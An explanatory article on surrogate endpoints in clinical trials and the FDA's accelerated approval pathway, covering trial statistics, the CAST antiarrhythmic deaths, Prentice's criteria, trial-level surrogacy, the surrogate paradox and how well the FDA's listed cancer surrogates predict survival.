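# Surrogate endpoints and accelerated drug approval: replacing outcome verification with cheaper measurements

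## What is a surrogate endpoint, and why use one to approve a drug?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that investigators use in a clinical trial in place of the outcome patients care about, because they expect it to predict that outcome. For example, a company testing a new blood pressure pill will normally measure blood pressure rather than count strokes, because this takes less time and fewer patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines for sale in the United States, has accepted surrogate endpoints for decades.

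In 1992, during the AIDS epidemic, the agency went further and created a pathway called accelerated approval. It lets a company sell a drug while the link between the measurement and the benefit is still unproven, provided the company later runs a trial to check. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) count 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021 in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*. Early HIV drugs came to market this way, as did imatinib, a highly successful treatment for one form of leukaemia, and aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug whose approval led three of the FDA's outside advisers to resign. Whether accelerated approval has been worthwhile depends mostly on how well the measurements predict benefit and whether companies finish the later trials.

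### Clinical endpoints and the three grades of surrogate

An endpoint is the precisely defined variable that investigators analyse to decide whether a treatment worked. A clinical endpoint measures directly how a patient feels, functions or survives. The FDA's draft guidance for drug companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), gives as examples survival time, the risk of major heart events, and patients' own reports of their symptoms and functioning.

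A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters to patients. It is usually a biomarker, such as a laboratory result, a scan or a physical sign. For example, people can't feel their cholesterol level, so lowering it helps them only if it leads to fewer heart attacks.

The FDA sorts surrogates into three grades according to the evidence that connects them to benefit, using definitions from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016). A candidate surrogate is one that researchers are still evaluating, and the FDA cannot base an approval on it. One example is the blood level of p-tau181, a form of the protein tau, which researchers have proposed for monitoring treatment in Alzheimer's trials. The only Alzheimer's surrogate in the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* is a reduction in amyloid plaques, which are protein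 deposits in the brain.

A reasonably likely surrogate has a strong biological or epidemiological rationale but too little trial data to confirm that it predicts clinical benefit. It can support accelerated approval only. In pulmonary tuberculosis, the FDA has accepted "sputum culture conversion", meaning that a laboratory can no longer grow the bacterium from what the patient coughs up, as reasonably likely to predict that the infection will resolve. This example comes from the FDA's *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance that was still not final in May 2026, according to the trade publication Clinical Leader (2026). The draft sets no numerical threshold for "reasonably likely". The FDA calls it a matter of judgement that depends on how plausible the biology is and what data exist, and it does not accept evidence that a drug is merely active in the body.

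LDL cholesterol is in the top grade, validated surrogates. Surrogates in this grade have a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence, usually from several randomised trials, that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) lists lower LDL cholesterol as a validated surrogate for fewer cardiovascular events, and notes that the FDA has approved statins, ezetimibe and the newer PCSK9 inhibitors on that basis. Other validated surrogates include blood pressure for stroke and HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) for the damage diabetes does to small blood vessels.

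A surrogate's grade applies only to a particular use. For example, the FDA accepts bone mineral density as the main endpoint for an osteoporosis drug in men, but only after the same drug has reduced new spinal fractures in postmenopausal women. The agency decides whether to accept a surrogate for each new drug by considering the disease, the patients, how the drug works and the treatments already available.

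### Trials and endpoints in cancer

Companies have used accelerated approval heavily for cancer drugs, so a good part of the evidence about it is described in the terms used in cancer trials.

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients receive the new drug and which receive a placebo or the existing treatment. The two groups should differ only in their treatment and by chance, and statisticians can estimate how large a difference chance could produce. In a single-arm trial, every patient receives the drug, so investigators have to compare the results with those of earlier patients or with what doctors know about the usual course of the disease. The FDA warns that such comparisons often carry a high potential for bias, because the two sets of patients may differ in how ill they were, what else they were taking, or when follow-up began.

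A single-arm trial can still be informative when the outcome would hardly ever occur without treatment. The standard example is substantial tumour shrinkage. The response rate is the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount, which under RECIST, the usual criteria for solid tumours, is at least 30 per cent of the summed tumour diameters. If a third of patients respond, the drug very probably caused the shrinkage. Survival is harder to attribute to the drug because some patients with advanced cancer live much longer than others regardless of treatment, and a single-arm trial with impressive survival may have enrolled the healthier ones. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the FDA's cancer centre has since stated a preference for randomised trials even for accelerated approval, while still allowing single-arm trials in some circumstances.

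Two other cancer endpoints measure time. Overall survival is the time from entering a trial to death from any cause. It is a clinical endpoint and is very hard to misjudge. Progression-free survival is the time until the cancer grows by a set amount or the patient dies, whichever comes first. Despite its name, it mostly measures tumour growth on scans, and a patient whose scan shows progression may feel no different at the time. The FDA treats it as a surrogate.

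Statisticians compare two groups on a measure of this kind using the hazard ratio. This is the event rate among treated patients who have not yet had an event, divided by the same rate in the control group. A hazard ratio of 1 means no difference. A hazard ratio of 0.75 for survival means that at any given moment patients on the drug are dying at three quarters the rate of the controls.

If death rates are constant over time, a hazard ratio of 0.75 means that median survival is a third longer, not 25 per cent longer. The ratio alone doesn't show how much time patients gain, because that depends on how long they would otherwise have lived. Median survival increases by eight months if it would have been 24 months, and by two months if it would have been six.

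### Why surrogates are cheaper

The statistical power of a trial that measures time to an event depends on the number of events, and only indirectly on the number of patients. For example, if all thousand patients in a trial are still alive, the trial provides no information about whether the drug prevents death.

How many events do investigators need? With two groups of equal size, the uncertainty (standard error) in the logarithm of the hazard ratio is roughly 2 divided by the square root of the number of events. Suppose the investigators want a two-sided 5 per cent test, meaning that a useless drug would show a "significant" difference in either direction only one time in twenty. Suppose they also want 90 per cent power, meaning a nine-in-ten chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Under the normal curve these two demands correspond to 1.96 and 1.28 standard errors, so the true log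 hazard ratio has to lie 3.24 standard errors from zero. Solving for the number of events gives 4 × 3.24² on top, or about 42:

events needed ≈ 42 / (ln HR)²

Suppose a drug cuts the death rate by a quarter, giving a hazard ratio of 0.75. The natural logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288, its square is 0.083, and the investigators need about 508 deaths to detect the effect. If the same drug has a larger effect on tumour growth, with a hazard ratio of 0.60 for progression, the logarithm is −0.511, the square is 0.261, and about 162 events are enough.

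Those events also come sooner. The table compares how many patients and months a trial needs with each endpoint, for an invented cancer in which, without the drug, the median time to progression is six months and median survival is 24 months. For simplicity, every patient enrols on the same day and the event rates stay constant.

| | Trial measuring survival | Trial measuring progression |
|---|---|---|
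| Hazard ratio | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Median without the drug | 24 months | 6 months |
| Median with the drug | 32 months | 10 months |
| Events needed | 508 | 162 |
| Patients enrolled | 1,000 | 250 |
| Follow-up until enough events | about 28 months | about 12 months |

So the company needs a quarter of the patients and less than half the follow-up time. In practice the difference in time would be larger, since recruiting 1,000 patients takes longer than recruiting 250.

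Much of the saving in this example comes from assuming that the drug reduces the risk of progression more than the risk of death. If the hazard ratio for progression had also been 0.75, the investigators would have needed the same 508 events and would have saved only time. The smaller trial also can't settle whether the drug extends survival. When it reaches its 162nd event, only about 64 of its 250 patients will have died, which gives roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting a survival hazard ratio of 0.75. The lack of a clear survival benefit at that stage would be weak evidence either way, so investigators would need to keep following these patients or run another trial.

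Besides saving money and time, surrogates can help researchers avoid an ethical problem. Once good blood pressure drugs exist, it would be unethical to give half the patients in a trial a placebo and wait for strokes. Researchers could instead compare the new drug with an old one, but the difference in strokes is likely to be small, and the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group notes that such trials could be very long, costly and perhaps infeasible.

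The FDA's 2026 draft guidance nonetheless describes a clinical endpoint as "preferred when feasible" and a surrogate as an alternative approach. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that this wording could signal a shift in the agency's thinking on accelerated approval, though the draft confirms that reasonably likely surrogates can still support that pathway.

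### Accelerated approval and regular approval

The FDA sets out the terms of accelerated approval in its 2024 draft. The drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition and offer a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. The company must show that the drug affects a reasonably likely surrogate, or a clinical endpoint that investigators can measure earlier than death or irreversible harm. The company may then sell the drug with a label disclosing that its benefit is uncertain. It must also run a confirmatory trial, which generally measures a clinical endpoint in the same disease, though cancer trials often enrol patients at an earlier stage of the disease. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA releases the company from the requirement and the drug moves to regular approval. The FDA may withdraw approval if the trial fails, if the company does not pursue it with due diligence,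 if other evidence shows that the drug is not safe or effective, or if the company promotes the drug misleadingly.

The law requires the same "substantial evidence" of effectiveness for accelerated approval as for traditional approval. The company has to show convincingly that its drug changed the surrogate, but it can wait until after approval to show that the change helps patients. Accelerated approval is therefore often described as having a lower standard of evidence, which is only partly right. In the meantime, some patients will take a drug that turns out not to help them, and because the early trials tend to be small or short, doctors will know less about its rare or delayed side effects.

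Other jurisdictions have different rules on surrogates. In *Surrogate endpoint in Alzheimer's disease*, Chen (2026) compares the American pathway with the conditional approvals that Japan introduced in 2017 and China in 2020, both of which allow surrogates. The European Union has had conditional authorisation since 2006, but its rules do not include the concept of a "reasonably likely" surrogate.

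Regular approval often rests on a surrogate too. According to the FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, the agency approved 45 per cent of new drugs on a surrogate endpoint between 2010 and 2012. After a regular approval, the company has no duty to verify that the drug's effect on the surrogate led to the expected clinical benefit. This seems reasonable for LDL cholesterol, because earlier trials of other drugs had already shown that lowering it benefits patients.

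Cancer drugs are less clear-cut, because the FDA lists response rate and progression-free survival in solid tumours as suitable for both accelerated and regular approval. Which one a drug gets depends on the disease, the size and duration of the effect, the remaining uncertainty, and how good the other treatments are. Two companies can therefore submit the same kind of tumour measurement, and only one may have to run a confirmatory trial. In *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, RAPS reports that a study in *JAMA* found that most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on surrogate endpoints.

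## When does improving a surrogate mean improving the outcome?

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack have premature beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These beats usually cause no symptoms, but survivors who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly from a ventricular rhythm too fast or chaotic to pump blood. In the 1980s doctors often prescribed drugs to suppress the premature beats, reasoning that this should reduce the risk of sudden death.

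The evidence for this looked reasonable. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) notes that earlier studies had found higher mortality among patients with frequent premature beats, regardless of how well their hearts pumped. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats. The FDA had approved both for life-threatening rhythm disturbances and for milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors were also giving them to patients whose premature beats were benign. By April 1989, according to the manufacturers, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs.

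Nobody had shown that these patients lived longer as a result. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set up the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out. According to Veeva's online copy of the trial record, 27 centres began randomising patients in June 1987. Each patient first took the drugs openly, and only those who responded went on to receive either a drug or a placebo, without knowing which. This design favoured the drugs, because the surrogate had already improved in every patient being compared.

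The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports the final count. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). This amounts to one additional death for every 21 patients treated. The difference is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, so the drugs had increased the kind of death they were supposed to prevent.

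### How surrogates fail

*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials: Are We Being Misled?* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes four causal arrangements in which a surrogate misleads investigators about a drug.

The surrogate may not be on the causal path to the outcome. Nicotine-stained fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but bleaching the fingers would not prevent cancer. The same could have been true of premature heartbeats, if damage from a heart attack caused both the beats and the fatal rhythms. Scientists have also debated whether amyloid plaques cause Alzheimer's disease or merely accompany it.

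The surrogate may also lie on only one of several paths to the outcome. For example, a cancer drug may shrink the tumour that doctors measure without affecting the small deposits elsewhere that will eventually kill the patient. The drug does some good, but less than we would expect from the correlation between tumour size and survival.

Sometimes a drug helps patients through a mechanism that the surrogate doesn't capture, and investigators who rely on the surrogate miss a real benefit. Maloney mentions beta blockers, which improved survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to premature heartbeats. A company that judged beta blockers by how many premature beats they suppressed would have undervalued them.

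Finally, the drug may do harm in a way that the surrogate does not measure. This is the most likely explanation for the excess deaths in CAST. If premature beats had only been a marker of damage, suppressing them would have left the two groups with about the same death rate. Echt and colleagues could not identify the mechanism, but Maloney describes a plausible one. Drugs of this type can turn symptomless premature beats into a lethally fast rhythm, or make the ventricles more likely to fall into a chaotic rhythm when part of the heart is suddenly short of blood.

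### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had already proposed a formal definition strict enough to exclude these cases. Under his definition, a measurement is a surrogate if a test of whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome, and let f(T | Z) be the distribution of outcomes among patients who receive treatment Z. Then the definition is:

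f(S | Z) = f(S) ⇔ f(T | Z) = f(T)

So the treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged exactly when it leaves the outcome unchanged. Checking this directly would take a large number of trials. Prentice therefore derived conditions that investigators can examine within one trial, and Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, wrote them out as four criteria:

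- The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
- The treatment affects the outcome: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
- The surrogate predicts the outcome: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
- The surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

The capture criterion, the most demanding one, requires that once doctors know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received does not improve their prediction of the outcome.

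Prentice's own example shows how hard this is to satisfy. He considered whether a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer could replace death from breast cancer in trials of mammography. Screened and unscreened women would need the same risk of dying from breast cancer, both among those with an advanced diagnosis and among those without one. Equal risk among women without the diagnosis requires a broad definition of "advanced" that leaves out only cancers with very little risk, while equal risk among women with it requires a narrow definition. There may be no definition that meets both requirements.

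The criterion also ties a surrogate to particular treatments. Blood pressure might capture the difference between two blood pressure drugs, but probably not between two cholesterol drugs. Prentice described himself as "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea of surrogate endpoints. He cited the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, in which the intervention group improved its blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol relative to the control group, but without the expected difference in deaths from coronary heart disease.

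The criteria have several practical problems. They require a trial that has already shown an effect on the outcome, and anyone who has such a trial has less need of a surrogate. *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000) gives an example from two large trials of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. Time to progression was very closely correlated with survival (0.94 after allowing for treatment). But the treatment's effect on survival had a p-value of 0.079, just short of conventional significance, so on a strict reading the surrogate failed the criteria.

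The capture criterion also requires investigators to prove a negative. After they adjust for the surrogate, the treatment should have no remaining effect on the outcome, and a trial may find no significant remaining effect merely because it is small. Some statisticians therefore preferred to estimate how much of the effect the surrogate explains:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect on the outcome after adjusting for the surrogate ÷ effect before adjusting)

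In the ovarian cancer trials, the effect was 0.149 before adjustment and −0.051 after it, so the proportion explained was 134 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 73 to 195 per cent). The proportion explained is hard to interpret because it can exceed 100 per cent or fall below zero.

Berger (2004) argued in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* that the capture criterion only supports the inference that a drug that affects the outcome must also affect the surrogate. A regulator needs the converse, that a drug that affects the surrogate also affects the outcome, and the criterion doesn't guarantee it.

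Buyse and Molenberghs built an artificial data set in which the converse fails. The table shows their numbers with added labels.

| Surrogate result | Risk of a bad outcome | Patients without the drug | Patients with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 50 | 150 |
| Middling | 50% | 300 | 100 |
| Poor | 80% | 150 | 250 |
| Total with a bad outcome | | 280 of 500 | 280 of 500 |

The surrogate captures the drug's whole effect here, since the risk in each row is the same with or without the drug. The drug triples the number of patients with a good result but also moves many others from middling to poor, so the overall risk stays the same. A trial that reported only the share of patients with a good result, as cancer trials do when they report response rates, would make this drug look excellent.

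### Comparing effects across trials

Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues proposed a different approach, which is to look at how well the surrogate has predicted the results of past trials. It has two stages. For each randomised trial, the analysts estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome. Then they plot one against the other, with each trial as a single point, and fit a line:

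effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate + error

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the regression line accounts for. If R² is 1, every trial lies on the line, and a new drug's effect on the surrogate would predict its effect on the outcome exactly. If R² is 0, the effect on the surrogate does not help predict the effect on the outcome. R² measures trial-level surrogacy, the association across trials between effects on the surrogate and effects on the outcome. Prentice's criteria concern individual-level surrogacy, the association between the surrogate and the outcome among patients.

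There is no principled answer to how high R² should be. A value of 1 is unattainable in practice, and *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* describes the cut-offs used by Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care as arbitrary. In *Surrogate threshold effect*, Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) suggested a more useful number. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts, with 95 per cent confidence, a non-zero effect on the outcome.

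Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, calculated it for advanced colorectal cancer from ten trials with 3,089 patients. Their line was:

log HR for survival = 0.03 + 0.81 × log HR for progression

The correlation between the two effects was 0.99 (R² of about 0.98). The threshold was a progression-free survival hazard ratio of 0.86, so a drug that cut the rate of progression or death by more than 14 per cent should also extend survival.

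However, this result depended heavily on one trial of only 150 patients, in which the treatment did extremely well on both measures. Without that trial, the correlation fell to 0.74 and the threshold moved to 0.77. The authors found nothing wrong with the trial and kept it, but they also fitted a second line using a method less sensitive to extreme points. Its slope was 0.45 instead of 0.81. For a drug with a progression hazard ratio of 0.80, the original line predicts a 14 per cent cut in the death rate, while the second predicts 6 per cent.

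These thresholds apply when the drug's effect on the surrogate is known exactly. A real trial only estimates that effect, so its whole confidence interval has to fall below the threshold. A trial with a hazard ratio of 0.60 and 162 events, like the progression trial in the worked example above, has a 95 per cent confidence interval that extends up to about 0.82, which is below the threshold of 0.86 but above the threshold of 0.77.

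With a less effective drug, using a surrogate may not reduce the number of events a trial needs. If the observed hazard ratio for progression is 0.80, the upper end of the interval falls below 0.86 only after about 2,900 events. By the formula in the previous section, investigators could detect a 14 per cent cut in the death rate directly with about 1,850 deaths. They would still get the progression results sooner, but they would need more events to reach a less certain conclusion.

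The relationship between surrogate and outcome can also change as treatments improve. Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) report in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* that a later analysis of 22 trials in advanced colorectal cancer, with 16,762 patients, found an R² of only 0.46. They suggest that the earlier figure held when patients had few effective options after their cancer progressed. Once better drugs became available for that stage, what happened before progression had less influence on how long patients lived.

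### Why a marker can predict survival in patients but not in trials

Breast cancer trials show that a surrogate can predict individual patients' outcomes without predicting a treatment's effect on those outcomes. Patients often receive drugs before surgery, and some have a pathological complete response, meaning that the pathologist finds no remaining invasive cancer in the removed tissue. Buyse, Saad and colleagues discuss an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients who had a complete response suffered recurrence, death or similar events at 0.44 times the rate of those who did not. But the trial-level R² was 0.03, meaning that how much a treatment raised the complete response rate barely predicted how much it delayed those events.

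A surrogate can predict an outcome even when improving the surrogate doesn't improve the outcome. One explanation is that the same patients tend to do well on both measures. If slow-growing cancers are both easier to clear and less likely to return, complete responses will predict survival even if producing more of them doesn't extend survival. Analysts can adjust for known prognostic factors, such as tumour stage, but not for unknown ones.

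A drug may also affect survival independently of the surrogate, for example through a lethal side effect. If that side effect is equally common with every drug, a larger effect on the surrogate will still predict a better outcome. But if the drugs that clear the most tumour are also the most toxic, the extra harm can cancel the extra benefit, leaving no relationship between a drug's effect on the surrogate and its effect on survival.

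Buyse, Saad and colleagues think the most important reason that more complete responses may not lead to a survival difference in a trial is that doctors act on the surrogate. When a patient does not have a complete response, doctors may give more aggressive treatment after surgery. If that treatment works, survival in the group that received the weaker drug catches up, and the difference between the groups disappears even if complete response really was a step towards longer life.

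The R² of 0.03 is uncertain. Critics pointed out that the analysis had only 12 trials, which compared very different treatments in patients with different types of breast cancer. The confidence interval went up to 0.25. Random error in each trial's estimates also pulls an uncorrected R² towards zero. In an example from Schultzberg's (2026) paper on evaluating AI products, *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, a true value of 0.6 appears as 0.24. The breast cancer result is therefore better evidence that nobody has demonstrated trial-level surrogacy than that it doesn't exist, though it does show that a strong association among patients is not enough to establish it.

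In early HER2-positive breast cancer, a type with high levels of a particular growth-promoting protein, the surrogate was disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies. It was strongly associated with overall survival at both the patient and trial levels. Buyse, Saad and colleagues cite eight trials with 21,480 patients that tested drugs against this protein after surgery. The correlation among patients was 0.90, and the trial-level R² was 0.85, though only after the analysts excluded one outlying trial. Trials can report disease-free survival years earlier, because it takes about six years for a fifth of patients to have a recurrence or die, and about 13 years for a fifth to die.

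Schultzberg also proves that neither level implies the other. Suppose the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect within every trial, but the same improvement in the surrogate improves the outcome a lot in some trials and very little in others. Then the effects on the surrogate may not predict the effects on the outcome across trials. Conversely, suppose every drug in a class lowers both a marker and mortality by separate routes, always in the same proportion. The trial-level R² will be 1 even though the marker has no effect on mortality. That surrogate would work well until someone invented a drug that lowered the marker without acting through the route that lowers mortality.

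### The surrogate paradox

In the worst case, a drug makes the outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and CAST is the usual example.

Suppose that 10 per cent of patients with a good marker die, and 20 per cent of patients with a bad one. Without the drug, half the patients have a good marker, so mortality is 15 per cent. The drug raises the share with a good marker to 70 per cent. Anyone relying on the marker would predict:

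0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 20% = 13%

But suppose the drug also has a toxic effect that adds four percentage points of mortality for everyone who takes it. Now 14 per cent of treated patients with a good marker die, and 24 per cent of those with a bad one:

0.70 × 14% + 0.30 × 24% = 17%

Out of every thousand patients, the marker predicts 20 fewer deaths, and the drug actually causes 20 more.

Treated patients with good markers still die less often than those with bad ones, by the same ten points as before, so a doctor who looked only at treated patients would see no problem. This is why a finding that patients who respond to a drug live longer than those who do not is not very informative. The capture criterion fails here because patients with the same marker have different risks depending on whether they took the drug, but investigators can only discover this by counting deaths in both groups.

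With the same 5 per cent test and 90 per cent power as before, a trial would need about 240 patients to detect the improvement in the marker, and about 14,000 to detect the rise in mortality from 15 to 17 per cent. The harm in CAST was large enough to show up in about 1,500 patients, but a company could easily run a convincing surrogate trial of the drug in this example with almost no chance of noticing that it increases mortality.

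The paradox can occur without a toxic side effect. Suppose a drug improves a marker in nine patients out of ten, but the marker doesn't affect survival in those nine. In the tenth patient, the marker strongly affects survival, and the drug makes it worse. The drug improves the marker on average, and a better marker improves survival on average, yet the drug reduces average survival. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) makes the general point that even knowing the surrogate has a beneficial causal effect on the outcome is not enough to exclude the paradox.

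*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out a treatment improving the surrogate but worsening the outcome. First, better surrogate values must go with better outcomes. Second, for any cut-off in the surrogate, the share of patients on the better side must be at least as large with the treatment as without it. Third, among patients with the same surrogate value, those on the treatment must do at least as well as those off it.

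The drug that moved patients from middling results to both good and poor ones violates the condition about the whole distribution. Investigators can check that condition in a surrogate trial by reporting all the results, not just the share of responders. The toxic drug violates the condition about patients with the same surrogate value. Nobody can check that condition for a new drug without outcome data, so support for it has to come from other evidence.

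### What mechanism and causal inference add

Trial-level evidence comes from drugs already tested, so applying it to a new drug requires some reason to think that the new one will behave similarly. Knowledge of how the drug works can provide that reason. In colorectal cancer, Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues analyzed trials of conventional chemotherapy and were not sure that their findings would hold for antibodies such as bevacizumab, which act quite differently. LDL cholesterol is easier to trust as a surrogate because drugs that lower it in several different ways have all reduced heart attacks, which a peculiarity of any one drug can't explain.

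Mechanism is weak evidence on its own, though. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a three-level framework that is widely accepted among bodies that advise health systems on which treatments to fund. Biological plausibility is the lowest level, followed by an association between the surrogate and the outcome among patients, and then trial-level evidence at the top.

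CAST supports this ranking. Doctors had a plausible theory that suppressing premature beats would prevent fatal rhythms, but they knew much less about what else the drugs did to a damaged heart. Likewise, doctors could know that dense bones break less often and still not know that fluoride can make bone denser without making it stronger. Good mechanistic evidence has to cover the drug's other effects as well as the surrogate's role in the disease.

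Causal-inference methods address a different weakness, in the capture criterion itself. Randomisation makes the treated and untreated groups comparable at the start of a trial, but treated and untreated patients who later have the same marker value may not be comparable, because the drug has changed which patients have which value.

Suppose half the patients are robust, with a good marker and 10 per cent mortality, and half are frail, with a bad marker and 20 per cent mortality. A drug gives half of the frail patients a good marker but has no effect on anyone's survival. Among untreated patients with a good marker, 10 per cent die. Among treated patients with a good marker, a third are frail, so 13.3 per cent die. An investigator who adjusted for the marker might wrongly conclude that the drug helps patients through the marker and harms them in some other way.

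Frailty affects both the marker and survival here, and Prentice's model does not account for such common causes. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that comparing patients who happen to have the same surrogate value is therefore not equivalent to experimentally setting the surrogate to that value.

To avoid the error, statisticians define a drug's effect by comparing what would happen to the same patient with and without it. One approach, called principal stratification, groups patients by how their surrogate would respond to treatment. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* lists two requirements for a valid surrogate under this approach. The treatment must affect the outcome only in patients whose surrogate it also affects, and the surrogate must predict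 the outcome well in future trials. In the example above, statisticians using this approach would look at the frail patients whose marker improved and see that they gained nothing.

Nobody can identify those patients, because a treated patient with a good marker might have had one without the drug, and no trial observes the same person both with and without it. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* that most causal criteria for surrogates share this problem, and that for some of them even an infinite number of randomised trials would not supply the missing information.

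A more practical method is the surrogate index, which uses past data to predict the long-term outcome from several early measurements and what doctors knew about each patient before treatment. In the example, including frailty would give the correct answer, because the model would predict 20 per cent mortality for frail patients whatever their marker.

The method assumes that the model includes the important common causes, that the relationship between early measurements and outcome is the same in the past data as in the new trial, and that the early measurements together capture the drug's whole effect. The last assumption is Prentice's capture criterion. It is more plausible for a set of measurements than for a single marker, but Margueritte and colleagues point out that it still fails if the drug affects the outcome directly or through something nobody measured.

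## How well tested are the surrogates the FDA accepts?

### The FDA's table of surrogates

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires the FDA to publish a list of the surrogate endpoints it has used to approve drugs. The agency has published the list since 2018 and updates it every six months. The list has over 200 entries, grouped by whether the patients are adults or children and whether the disease is cancer. Each entry gives the disease, the patients, the surrogate, the type of drug, and whether the surrogate suits accelerated or regular approval. The FDA also includes some surrogates that no company has yet used to win an approval, such as total kidney volume in polycystic kidney disease.

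Some of these surrogates need much less testing than others. Few doctors would ask for a meta-analysis before accepting blood potassium as the endpoint for a drug that treats dangerously high potassium. It is much less obvious that a small increase in dystrophin, a muscle protein, will help a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy walk for longer. *Confirming Hope*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, criticises the FDA for not publishing the strength of the evidence for each surrogate and asks it to state which clinical outcome each one is supposed to predict. According to the memo, companies use the FDA's list to design their trials and regard the surrogates on it as accepted, although the FDA warns that it decides case by case.

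The evidence the FDA requires is also unclear. Officials used to say that a surrogate for regular approval usually had the support of at least a meta-analysis of clinical trials. According to the memo, they have more recently described a range of sources, including biological mechanism, laboratory models and epidemiology, without explaining how they weigh these sources.

If the FDA grants accelerated approval on a surrogate and the confirmatory trials don't show the expected benefit, it stops accepting the surrogate for that use and leaves it out of the table. This rule can't remove a bad surrogate that the agency uses only for regular approval, because those drugs have no required confirmatory trial.

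The FDA also seems to apply the rule loosely. It still lists progression-free survival for breast cancer, although bevacizumab lost its breast cancer approval after failing to improve survival or quality of life. It still lists delivery before 37 weeks as a surrogate for progesterone drugs, although in 2023 it withdrew Makena, which it had approved on that basis, after a failed confirmatory trial. There may be good reasons for keeping both, since one drug's failure doesn't prove a surrogate is useless, but the table doesn't give them.

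### Cancer surrogates and survival

The FDA has tested some of its cancer surrogates itself. Walia, Haslam and Prasad (2022), in *FDA validation of surrogate endpoints in oncology*, looked for every such analysis the agency had published since 2005. They found 15, all from 2014 or later, and only one reported a strong correlation between a surrogate and overall survival.

Five of the 15 looked only at individual patients, so they could not have shown trial-level surrogacy. The other ten compared effects across trials. The table lists some of their results, with each correlation (r) and its square, the trial-level R².

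| Cancer and treatment | Trials | Surrogate | r with survival | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukaemia, intensive chemotherapy | 8 | Event-free survival | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Acute myeloid leukaemia, intensive chemotherapy | 8 | Complete response | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Lung cancer, immunotherapy | 13 | Progression-free survival | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Lung cancer, mostly targeted drugs | 14 | Progression-free survival | 0.28 | 0.08 |
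| Advanced melanoma, several drug types | 13 | Progression-free survival | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Breast cancer, chemotherapy before surgery | 12 | Pathological complete response | 0.49 | 0.24 |

The strong result is for event-free survival in leukaemia, roughly the time until treatment fails, the disease returns or the patient dies. Progression-free survival had a weak or non-existent correlation with overall survival in five of the six analyses that compared them across trials, with r between 0.27 and 0.51. In the sixth, on lung cancer immunotherapy, r was 0.83, which counts as medium on the German scale that Walia and colleagues use, although they describe all six correlations as weak or non-existent.

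Two surrogates can also agree closely with each other without predicting overall survival. In the 14 lung cancer trials of mostly targeted drugs, the effect on response rate predicted the effect on progression-free survival very well (r = 0.94), but neither predicted the effect on overall survival. So when a drug improves both, we have little more reason to expect patients to live longer than if it had improved only one.

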